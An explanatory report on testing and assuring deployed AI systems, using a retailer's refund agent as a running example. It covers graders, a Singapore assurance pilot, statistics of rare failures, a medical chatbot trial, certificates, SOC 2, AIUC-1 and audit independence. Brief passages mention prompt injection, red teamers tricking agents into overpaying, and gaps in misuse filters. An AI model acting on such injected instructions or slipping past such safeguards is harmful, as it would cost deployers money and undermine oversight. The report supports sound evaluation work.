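An overall score can hide that difference. Litmus, a testing service from the Singaporean government's technology agency, GovTech, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so a chatbot could fail 80 prompts and still pass. According to IMDA, GovTech accepts some failures because no application can stop every creative attack, but a single failure in a high-stakes category requires investigation whatever the total. Teams may adjust a threshold after testing if they have evidence for the change and write it down. Only the retailer can say which of the refund agent's failures it could accept.

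### Who grades the answers?

Five hundred test conversations take a person several days to read, and the firm will want to repeat the test after every change. Most evaluators therefore automate at least part of the grading.

Fixed rules cost little to run and give the same result every time. A few lines of code can compare the payment with the correct amount. Fixed rules are much worse at judging language, because there are many ways to promise a 60-day return period, and a rule that searches for "60 days" will miss "two months".

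A second language model can grade more flexibly, but IMDA warns that such a judge may give different verdicts on different runs, favour longer answers, or have the same weakness it is meant to detect. A judge trained to grade one quality, such as toxicity, tends to be more consistent but less useful for anything else.

Even a good judge can apply the wrong standard. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. A general safety classifier may approve a kind, sensible reply. But the company might not want its refund chatbot to discuss self-harm at all, in which case the reply is a failure that the classifier cannot detect. Measures of "faithfulness" can also apply different standards. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) points out that one such score checks whether the source documents support an answer,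 while another checks only that they do not contradict it. If the returns policy doesn't mention worn shoes and the agent promises to take them back, its answer would fail the first check and pass the second.

A modest error rate in the grader can badly distort the result. Suppose the agent gives 1,000 replies, of which 20 are wrong. A grader that flags 90% of wrong replies and 5% of good ones will flag 18 wrong replies and 49 good ones. The agent's error rate will appear to be 6.7% instead of 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flags will be false alarms. If staff check only the flagged replies, they can correct the false alarms but will never see the two wrong replies that the grader missed.

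So people need to read a sample of the passes as well. Goh and colleagues recommend checking the evaluator against human judgements, and the humans should know the subject. For the refund agent, the best judges are probably the retailer's complaints staff, who know which exceptions the shop makes in practice.

### What happened when 17 deployers tried it

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to see how such testing works on real products. The pilot brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had a generative AI application. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest in eight other places. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the underlying model.

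The 17 products included an airport's virtual concierge, a hospital tool that summarises medical reports, a scam-checking service and an assistant for anti-money-laundering staff. Only five served the public. In 12, a person was involved before the output took effect, so most were less autonomous than the refund agent.

Deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, then about breaches of business-specific rules and about harmful content. Their specific concerns varied widely. Fourtitude, whose customer-service chatbot was for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending local religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its concierge refused questions it should have answered. A developer testing the model alone would have had little reason to look for either problem.

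Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks except for general risks such as toxic content. The British firm Advai tested the scam checker CheckMate first with public collections of attacks, then added 386 human-written prompts, including doctored content and subtle imitations of scams. IMDA reports that these tailored tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service.

The hospital case shows the benefit of grading intermediate steps as well as the final result. Changi General Hospital's tool extracts facts from patients' reports and recommends when each patient should be examined again. Its tester, SoftServe, compared the final recommendation with an expert's, but also checked the extracted facts separately and used the official guideline to work out which recommendation followed from them. A general score for summary quality might treat all missing facts alike, but omitting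 the number of polyps from a summary of a colonoscopy report could make it useless. It takes a clinician to judge which omissions matter that much.

The most common difficulty was finding test data, which 13 of the 17 pairs reported. The hospital had old patient records, but someone had to annotate them before a computer could use them for grading. Five pairs had trouble with confidentiality or security, which sometimes kept testers from accessing relevant data, the system's instructions or even the application itself. Five reported problems with technical access or speed, and four could not see enough of what happened inside the product. In three cases, the application's answers varied so much that the tests were hard to repeat.

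The pilot also showed that such tests are usually small. The partners spent so long deciding what to test that they had little time left for testing. Most used a few hundred test cases, though two testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Thirteen or fourteen of the 17 projects (the text and the table in the AI Verify Foundation's report differ) used a language model as a judge, usually with people checking it.

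The pilot's organisers did not ask for the test results, presumably because few companies would have volunteered otherwise. The pilot is therefore good evidence about the practical obstacles to testing, but it cannot show how well the products did or how many serious faults this kind of testing finds or misses. The participants also volunteered, so other deployers may be less well prepared.

### Why rare failures escape

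Suppose the software firm tests the agent on 300 representative conversations and it handles every one correctly. If the retailer expects 50,000 conversations a year, how many failures should the retailer prepare for?

If the agent fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of getting *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, which could still mean 500 failures in 50,000 conversations. The 95% upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of clean tests.

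| Clean tests, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures in 50,000 conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 2,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. If it is one in 1,000, a test of 300 conversations will miss the problem about 74% of the time, and the retailer will then encounter it roughly once a week.

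If a failure occurs once in 10,000 times, a tester needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 92,000 for a 99.99% chance. With 10,000 prompts, the chance is only 63%. A guest article by a testing company's co-founder in the AI Verify Foundation's report wrongly gives about 10,000 prompts as enough for 99.99% confidence, and IMDA repeats the figure.

The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the grader notices every failure, that the tests resemble real conversations, and that they are independent. Running 60 cases five times each provides less evidence than running 300 different cases, because the agent may handle those 60 well every time but have trouble with a kind of complaint that nobody included.

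Testers can find rare failures more efficiently by choosing difficult cases, as several firms in the pilot did with simulated customers and attacks. But if the system mishandles 20 of 300 complaints picked for their difficulty, the software firm has found 20 failures to fix and still doesn't know how often ordinary customers will have trouble. It needs two sets of tests, one that resembles normal traffic and one made up of difficult cases.

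Even 30,000 clean tests may give false comfort about fraud. A phrase that tricks the agent into paying a refund might appear in none of them, because no honest customer would write it. If one person finds the phrase and posts it online, hundreds of people could be using it within days, and the failure rate would rise even though the agent had not changed. A fixed limit on refunds per order, enforced by ordinary code, would protect against this better than any number of clean tests.

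### When real people use it

Evaluators can make a test case resemble a customer's message, but they usually decide in advance what it contains. Real people leave things out, misunderstand the answer or ignore it. A large trial of medical advice shows how much difference this can make.

Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and his colleagues recruited nearly 1,300 people online and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, for example see a GP or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or another method of their choice, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

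The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots' models, GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models identified the medical problem 95% of the time and recommended the right action about 56% of the time. People who used the same models identified the problem less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. People without a chatbot, most of whom used a search engine, identified the problem more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant advantage over those with one.

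The chatbot users in the trial made no better decisions than the comparison group. Without that group, a reader could have taken 44% as a sign that the chatbots were some help. The retailer could use the same method by randomly sending some customers to the agent and others to its staff, then comparing how many complaints each group had to make twice.

It is less clear who was at fault. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that the models had the medical knowledge but people struggled to get useful advice from them. Participants often revealed their symptoms bit by bit, and some ignored a correct diagnosis. But the chatbots also mixed good advice with bad, and small differences in wording could change the answer completely. Two participants gave GPT-4o symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the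 one who mentioned suddenly getting the "worst headache ever" to seek help immediately. It told the other, who described a "terrible headache", that it might be a migraine and that a dark room would help, advice that could have been fatal.

When deciding whether to release a product, who is to blame matters less than it seems. A shop cannot train its customers to write better complaints, so a design that depends on better complaints will fail in use. The software firm could have the agent ask for the order number and a photograph at the start, then test whether this helps.

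The researchers ran the trial in late 2024, and newer models may be better at asking the right questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, whereas someone with a real headache is more frightened and knows more about it than a written description contains. So the exact percentages probably don't apply to current products or real patients. But the trial shows that a model can score very high on complete, tidy questions and still provide no benefit to the people asking.

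### The same answer for different people

An answer can also be correct in general and wrong for the person who receives it. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and personal finance, using questions that anybody might ask, modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in the two fields described imaginary clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, who differed in things like income, debt, illness and isolation.

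An AI judge then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without and then with a description of the client who had asked. With the description, ratings stayed about the same or rose slightly for clients of low vulnerability, but fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable clients. The pattern held for all three models and both subjects.

To test whether users could avoid the problem by explaining their circumstances, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They asked professionals which facts mattered most and regular chatbot users which they would be likely to mention, and the two lists were very similar. With the extra facts, the rating of answers for highly vulnerable people rose to nearly 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge who knew nothing about them.

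The size of these gaps is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the AI judge against human experts. A judge that reads about a client's debts and illness may mark an answer down only because the client sounds fragile. The study also had only three clients at each level for each topic, and nobody acted on the advice. Still, it seems hard to dispute that a tester who doesn't know who will use a product cannot tell whether its advice suits them.

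The retailer has some of that knowledge. The agent might suggest that a customer buy a replacement coat now and claim the money back later. That helps most people, but it could leave someone short of money unable to pay the rent. If the retailer sells mainly to people on low incomes, it should test for this. The developer can't be expected to, because its model also serves luxury shops and law firms.

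### Testing at three levels

NIST has tried to combine these kinds of evidence in one programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which it announced in 2024. The pilot tested applications built on language models in three ways. Model testing checked whether an application could do what its makers claimed. Red teamers tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they might in ordinary life.

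NIST used harmless tasks as stand-ins for serious ones. In one, an application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a bank's chatbot must discuss accounts without revealing confidential details. The others were planning meals for people with particular needs and giving travel directions and recommendations.

This design is useful because an application can do well at one level and badly at another, and a single score would not show which kind of problem it has. If the refund agent answers test questions correctly but ordinary users come away with the wrong idea, the firm should look at how the agent explains itself. If ordinary users are happy but red teamers get money out of it, the firm has a security problem.

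Field testing in a programme like ARIA can come closer than laboratory testing to conditions in a shop, but it still doesn't involve the retailer's real customers. A recruited tester who pretends to have a torn coat has no money at stake, and probably won't lie very hard for a refund or give up in disgust after the second reply.

### Why hospitals test again

Hospitals faced the same problem before they had chatbots. Many American hospitals had bought a model from Epic, a medical records software company, to warn staff that a patient was developing sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

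One measure of such a model is how often it gives a higher risk score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Epic reported figures of 76% to 83%, but the Michigan researchers found 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. That may be a fair defence of the model, but it also implies that a hospital could not know from Epic's figures what to expect.

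In *External Validation of AI Models in Health Should Be Replaced with Recurring Local Validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argued that each hospital should test a model on its own data before using it and keep testing it afterwards, rather than rely on a few expert centres to test for everyone. A model that succeeds at one hospital may not succeed at the next, because patients, equipment and working habits differ, and a hospital's own circumstances change over time.

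Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) argued for shared centres in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*. These laboratories could build expertise and data that a small hospital lacks, and apply the same methods to competing products. Critics, including some Republican members of Congress, worried that the big hospital systems and technology companies behind the idea would end up judging their smaller competitors.

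The two positions are less opposed than the papers' titles suggest, and the researchers Michael Pencina and Nigam Shah signed both. A laboratory can screen out products that work nowhere, but it can't establish how well a product that passes will work on a particular ward, or whether the nurses there have started to ignore its alerts.

Capacity is the main obstacle to local testing. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said in 2024 that he did not believe a single American health system could properly validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat more encouraging survey results. Of the hospitals using predictive models, 61% had checked their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. Richer hospitals were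 more likely to have done so. But the survey asked only whether hospitals had evaluated their models, not how well, so Califf may still have been right about the quality of the work.

Recent guidance leaves much of this work to hospitals. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits many of them, and the Coalition for Health AI, which had promoted the laboratories, published voluntary recommendations that include monitoring the quality of AI tools after buying them. Hospitals that cannot do this alone still need outside help, so there is still a case for shared expertise.

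### Watching the agent at work

Once the refund agent is live, the retailer has evidence that no test could have supplied. For this reason, *How do we test and assure AI in government?* (2025), from the British government's CDDO, treats testing as continuous, from the first plans through to monitoring in use. But the evidence is awkward to use, and each source of it misses something.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
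|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Refusals that customers find unfair | Overpayments, and customers who give up |
| Payments matched with orders and chats | Double refunds, and promised refunds that never went out | Refunds that the agent wrongly refused |
| Random conversations read by staff | Errors that nobody complained about | Rare failures |
| Approval records for large refunds | Staff who approve everything within seconds | Small refunds that the agent pays alone |
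| Phone calls soon after a chat | Customers whom the agent failed to help | Customers who believed a wrong answer |

Complaints are a badly skewed measure, though the most tempting one because they take no effort to collect. A customer who receives $180 instead of $90 is unlikely to write in, and one who is wrongly told that the return period has ended may believe it. If complaints fall after the launch, the agent may be doing well, or customers may no longer be able to find a human to complain to.

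Matching payments with orders is much stronger evidence, because the retailer can check every refund instead of a sample. A short program could flag each case in which the refund exceeded the price, or in which the agent promised money and none left the account. A language model would be needed only to judge whether the agent had made a promise. To find wrongly refused refunds, somebody has to read conversations. As in the earlier calculation, finding no errors in 300 conversations is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%.

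Deployers can also use records to check how carefully people review the system's output. Before launch, the retailer could only assume that employees would read each large refund request. Afterwards, it can see that one employee approved all 400 requests, at an average of four seconds each. It could slip in a few obviously wrong requests, with the payment disabled, and count how many are approved. The AI Verify Foundation suggests looking at where people ignore or overrule a system's output, since frequent corrections of the same kind point to a fault in the system.

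All this depends on keeping the right records. If the log contains only the finished reply, nobody can later tell which passage of the policy the agent had read or whether it called the payment function. The AI Verify Foundation found that not every application keeps this much detail from live use, and that companies may need to remove personal data before anyone can examine it. The retailer should decide before launch what the logs will record and who may see the software firm's logs, because it cannot fill in missing records afterwards.

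Monitoring should also lead to new tests. IMDA advises testing again at regular intervals, after significant changes to the product, and when users' feedback shows that the original tests missed something. For example, customers might start uploading videos of damaged goods, or the retailer might begin selling furniture, when the original test cases covered neither. The software firm may not notice these changes unless the retailer reports them. The tests are also worth repeating when the developer changes the model, which it may do without either company asking.

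A firm can also use an automated judge to scan live conversations, and it may have to if there are 50,000 of them. The firm then needs to keep checking the judge for as long as it is in use. If customers' language or the agent's style changes, the judge may stop detecting a type of error, and the dashboard will show fewer errors as a result.

### Small companies

A bank can hire people to do all this, but the retailer in the example may have just one person who looks after its website. Singapore AISI lists what evaluators need, including realistic test data, reliable graders, a technical connection to the product, experts in the subject, and an understanding of the relevant law. The retailer's complaints staff are experts in the subject, but it has very little else on the list.

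A deployer that hires a specialist tester still has to do some of the work. Many projects in the Singapore pilot needed 50 to 100 hours of combined effort from tester and deployer, and the deployer had to supply data, access and people who knew the business. If a shop cannot spare its best complaints handler for a week, someone with no experience of handling returns will design its test.

The software firm could do most of the technical work once and reuse it for all its customers. A test for double payments is much the same for a shoe shop as for a clothes shop. But the firm also wants to sell the agent, and the retailer would have trouble telling a thorough test from a flattering one. Public bodies can help a little. The pilot's organisers planned to continue it in another form, such as an assurance clinic, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*

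Almost any company can run some useful checks. Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators with few resources start with a small, focused set of cases. Two complaints handlers could spend an afternoon testing a trial version of the agent on the 50 most awkward cases they remember. Even if those cases were typical, 50 passes would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%, so they would prove little about safety. But if the agent wrongly promises a 60-day return period on the third attempt, the retailer has found a fault that neither the developer's benchmarks nor the software firm's demonstration had revealed, and it can refuse to launch until somebody fixes it.

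## What does a certificate or audit opinion show?

A shop that cannot test the refund agent thoroughly may ask the software firm for proof that someone else has tested it. The firm might send a certificate for the way it manages AI, a certificate for the agent itself, or an accountant's report on its controls. A buyer could take any of these to mean that the agent is safe, though the assessors examined different things. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, has called for action on "expectation gaps" about what AI assessments involve and their limits.

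| Document | What the assessor examines | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate (ISO/IEC 42001) | How an organisation handles AI: its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews | How often any particular system fails |
| Product certificate | One version of a product, against a published list of requirements | Later versions, other settings, and anything missing from the list |
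| Accountant's report on controls (such as SOC 2) | Whether stated controls are well designed and, in the fuller kind of report, whether they worked over a period | Risks that the controls do not address |

### Certificates for an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage AI and its risks. The organisation must assess those risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records to check whether the organisation does these things.

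The organisation makes many of the important judgements itself, including how much risk to accept and which parts of its business to submit for certification. Suppose the software firm decides that wrong payments below $150 are tolerable, writes down its reasons and has a director sign them. A certifier could find this procedure sound without testing the agent. If the agent then paid $149 to anyone who asked twice, the certificate would still be accurate, but the firm would have to show at its next audit that it had noticed the problem and responded.

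The certificate does give the retailer information that no test of the agent could. A test shows how the agent behaved in March. The certificate covers the management system, and if that system works, somebody will repeat the test when the developer changes the model in April.

Accreditation bodies check the organisations that certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for these certifiers, including what their auditors need to know about AI. The certifier checks the software firm, but only the firm has to check how the agent behaves.

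Certifiers were operating before those rules existed. According to Sensiba, an American certifier, the accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. A year later, DSIT reported that the British accreditation body, UKAS, was still running a pilot.

### Certificates for a product

A product certifier tests a sample against a published list of requirements. This works well for kettles, because the ones sold are the same as the one tested and don't change afterwards. The refund agent changes whenever the software firm edits its instructions or the developer updates the model. A useful certificate would have to specify the model version, the instructions and the connected tools, and somebody would have to decide which changes invalidate it.

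Assessors also have few standards to certify AI systems against. DSIT says technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what requirements AI systems, or the people who assess them, should meet. The British Standards Institution already sells independent tests of algorithms, models and datasets, and uses an ISO/IEC document on bias to make its measurements consistent. But people can agree on how to measure bias without agreeing on how large a difference between two groups' refunds is acceptable.

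### What an accountant's opinion means

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that, in their opinion, the controls were effective in all material respects. This gives a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. For limited assurance, they do less work and state only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the controls were not effective in all material respects.

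An audit can reach a strong conclusion about an unimportant claim. An accountant could give reasonable assurance that the software firm has a written refund policy, but that assurance would be almost worthless to the retailer. Legal liability may encourage narrow claims. NTIA reports one commenter's view that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Answers to such questions are easier to defend in court, but whether the agent is safe enough for this shop is not such a clear-cut question.

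American software companies commonly show their customers a SOC 2 report. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, describes the SOC 2 criteria as the framework that licensed, independent accountants use to assess controls over an organisation's information systems. The criteria come from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Only security is compulsory, so the software firm can leave out processing integrity and still obtain a clean report, which would have very little bearing on whether customers get the right refund.

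A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. Suppose one control requires a second engineer to approve every change to the agent's instructions. The auditor picks 25 changes at random and finds a recorded approval for each. With a sample that small, as many as 11% of all changes could still lack an approval (at 95% confidence). The control requires only an approval, so it would pass even if the engineer approved each change within four seconds, or approved a change that made the agent far too generous.

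The retailer therefore needs to read the description of the controls as well as the opinion. It should also check the date, because the AICPA has proposed revising the criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

### SOC 2 with AIUC-1

An accountant can complete a SOC 2 examination without trying to provoke the refund agent into a mistake. In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that adds such tests. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations describe the offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*,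 calls it a promising step and reports that testers will retest the agents every quarter. Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, was the first to audit against AIUC-1, so she has an interest in the offering's success.

The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, says agents need their own standard because an agent that acts wrongly may have opened data it should not see or started a process in another system before its developer can correct it. When a model only gives answers, its developer can correct a mistake in the next round of training.

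Two companies' announcements give some idea of the testing behind AIUC-1 certification. KPMG (2026) obtained it for one platform, aIQ Capture, after more than 900 technical tests for problems such as invented facts and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, refers to thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. It already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, so a customer could compare these with its AIUC-1 certificate. The numbers of tests and scenarios measure effort, but a buyer would learn more from a list of the tests that the agent failed and what the company did about them.

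In the joint offering, the accountant could check that only authorised engineers can raise the refund agent's $150 limit, and the testers could try to talk the agent into paying twice. But if the testers used a demonstration shop with its own returns policy, they would not discover that the agent misreads the retailer's policy.

Quarterly retesting is much better than a single test, but faults can still go undetected between tests. If the developer introduced a fault by updating the model the day after a test, the agent would have about 12,500 conversations with the retailer's customers before the next test. According to Sensiba, AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. This helps the standard keep up with new attacks, but two certificates issued a year apart may be based on different requirements.

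### The White House accord

The largest AI developers have promised outside audits of their own. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the two-page accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

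Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
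3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The external auditor checks only whether a control does what the company intended. Suppose a developer designs a filter to stop 60% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and the auditor finds that it stops 60%. The control is operating as intended. The company and its board committee decide whether 60% is enough. The signatories make a much larger claim when they conclude that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence that the technology itself is operating as intended.

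Even the narrow question is worth asking, because it covers failures like Anthropic's eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse. An outsider who tested the filters every few months might have found that gap sooner.

Desai criticises the accord for requiring independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks, and customers could mistake the favourable report for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and methods, and independent review of their work.

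Schellman sells this kind of assessment, and stricter qualifications would probably bring it customers and keep out some competitors. The criticism still seems right, because the accord's third layer could cover anything from METR's reviews of Anthropic to a week's work by a firm with no experience of language models.

### What would make an assessor independent?

Eleven days before the accord, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter with a stricter definition, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, a frontier AI company that lets outside evaluators work inside it should not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make their payment depend on what they find. The company should let in several organisations with different expertise, and give them access similar to that of its own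 senior staff who assess the same risks. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details, publish their findings. They should also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding after an unflattering report.

Several signatories run organisations that could be hired for this work, but others, such as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, are university professors.

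Much of the industry would find these conditions hard to meet. A large accountancy firm that sells consulting to an AI company would break the rule against other significant business. Small testing organisations may have no consulting arm, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that they are vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. For example, a tester with three clients has a financial reason to avoid offending any of them.

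An independent assessor can still answer the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Bogen, one of the article's three writers, had earlier argued that impartial assessors need to work without constraints on what they investigate or how they describe the results, whereas under the accord a company could negotiate both.

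### The British market

Britain has tried to build up outside assessment as an industry. In its roadmap, DSIT estimated that the UK market for AI assurance had more than 524 companies, 12,500 workers and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Third-party assessors made up a relatively small part of that market. DSIT thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed the barriers to adopting AI.

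DSIT found it hard to judge the quality of AI assurance services. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could lead to harm. Assessors had trouble hiring people who understood machine learning, law and standards, and their clients often withheld information for fear of exposing secrets, or had never recorded it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) similarly called the field fragmented and largely ad hoc.

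DSIT considered certifying assessors' methods, accrediting their firms, and certifying or registering individual assessors. It chose to start with individuals. Certifying methods could suggest agreement where none existed, and would make it harder for firms to change their methods as they learned more. It might also be slow. DSIT cited a survey on a certification scheme for cybersecurity products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

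In the roadmap, Keir Starmer's government promised a consortium to work on skills and access to information, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods that would open for applications in spring 2026. His government ended in 2026, and the official page now labels the roadmap as that government's paper.

### Who is competent to judge what?

No single qualification would cover all of this work. DSIT's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that people who audit a company's governance need stronger skills in leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Desai similarly distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand attacks and model behaviour, from assurance professionals, who are used to judging controls and evidence.

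| Assessor | Well placed to verify | Poorly placed to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | Whether stated controls existed and worked over a period, and whether records support a claim | What a model can do, or how it will respond to a new attack |
| Certifiers | Whether an organisation or product meets a published standard | Risks that the standard omits |
| Technical testers | How a model or system behaves under test, and how easily someone can misuse it | Whether the company will follow its procedures after they leave |
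| Insurers | Which failures lead to claims, and roughly what they cost | Harm that nobody claims for, and failures too new to have a record |

Accountants have useful habits, such as refusing to accept a claim without evidence, and a profession that can discipline them. But CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), which announced a joint paper with the AICPA, goes too far in describing them as uniquely positioned to close the gap in public trust over privacy, bias and misuse. An accountant can establish that the software firm tested its agent for bias every month, but may need a specialist to judge whether the test was any good. PwC UK (2025) keeps these jobs apart, selling formal assurance over AI controls separately from testing AI tools and advising on their risks.

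Technical testers can examine a system's behaviour directly if its developer gives them access. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* observes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check whether their software is reliable, secure and free of harmful bias. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says that outside assessors can bring fresh methods and specialist knowledge, particularly in classified fields, but cannot replace a company's own safety work. Its members have an obvious interest in saying so, though their staff do know the models best and are on site every day.

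Insurers are newer to the field. Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* reports that some have begun to offer AI-related cover while Deloitte, EY and PwC develop AI assurance services. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, so it has more reason than most assessors to be right. But it only has to care about the losses it insures. For the refund agent, those might include lawsuits and fraudulent payments, but a customer who was wrongly refused $90 and gave up would cost the insurer nothing.

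AIUC combines several of these roles. Schellman describes the company as offering certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. If AIUC insures the agents it certifies, careless certification will cost it money, which is a good argument for combining the roles. But it earns money from selling both certificates and insurance, and an insurer can protect itself by excluding a risk from the policy without making the agent any safer. Before relying on the certificate, the retailer should find out whether the policy covers the failures it worries about.

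### An attempt to assess process and results together

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University present a method that covers both how an organisation built a system and how the system turned out. They give the assessor a responsibility matrix, an interview guide, a maturity matrix and a report template.

The assessor begins by naming the people in six roles, from the leaders who wanted the system to the users and the communities it affects. The responsibility matrix shows how much each should be involved at each stage, starting with the decision whether to use AI. The assessor interviews these people and collects the data, code, models and documents. The maturity matrix divides each stage into topics, and the assessor then grades every topic twice, for process and for outcome, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.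 For the refund agent, one process grade would depend on whether the software firm had studied how the retailer's staff handled complaints, and the matching outcome grade on whether the agent fitted into the staff's work.

The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. Three describe how well the system meets expected practice. An assessor who could not see enough to judge must give the other grade, "inadequate access", instead of a weak pass.

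Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues count anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system as a third party. Their definition is looser than NIST's and seems to include an assessor from another department of the same company.

The method was tried on two systems, and the interviews uncovered problems that no benchmark would have. One system was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. Interviews with four employees revealed that leaders had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. Nobody had properly consulted its intended users. The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed, a user of the system, wanted to know how the model's output affected people later on but had no way to find out.

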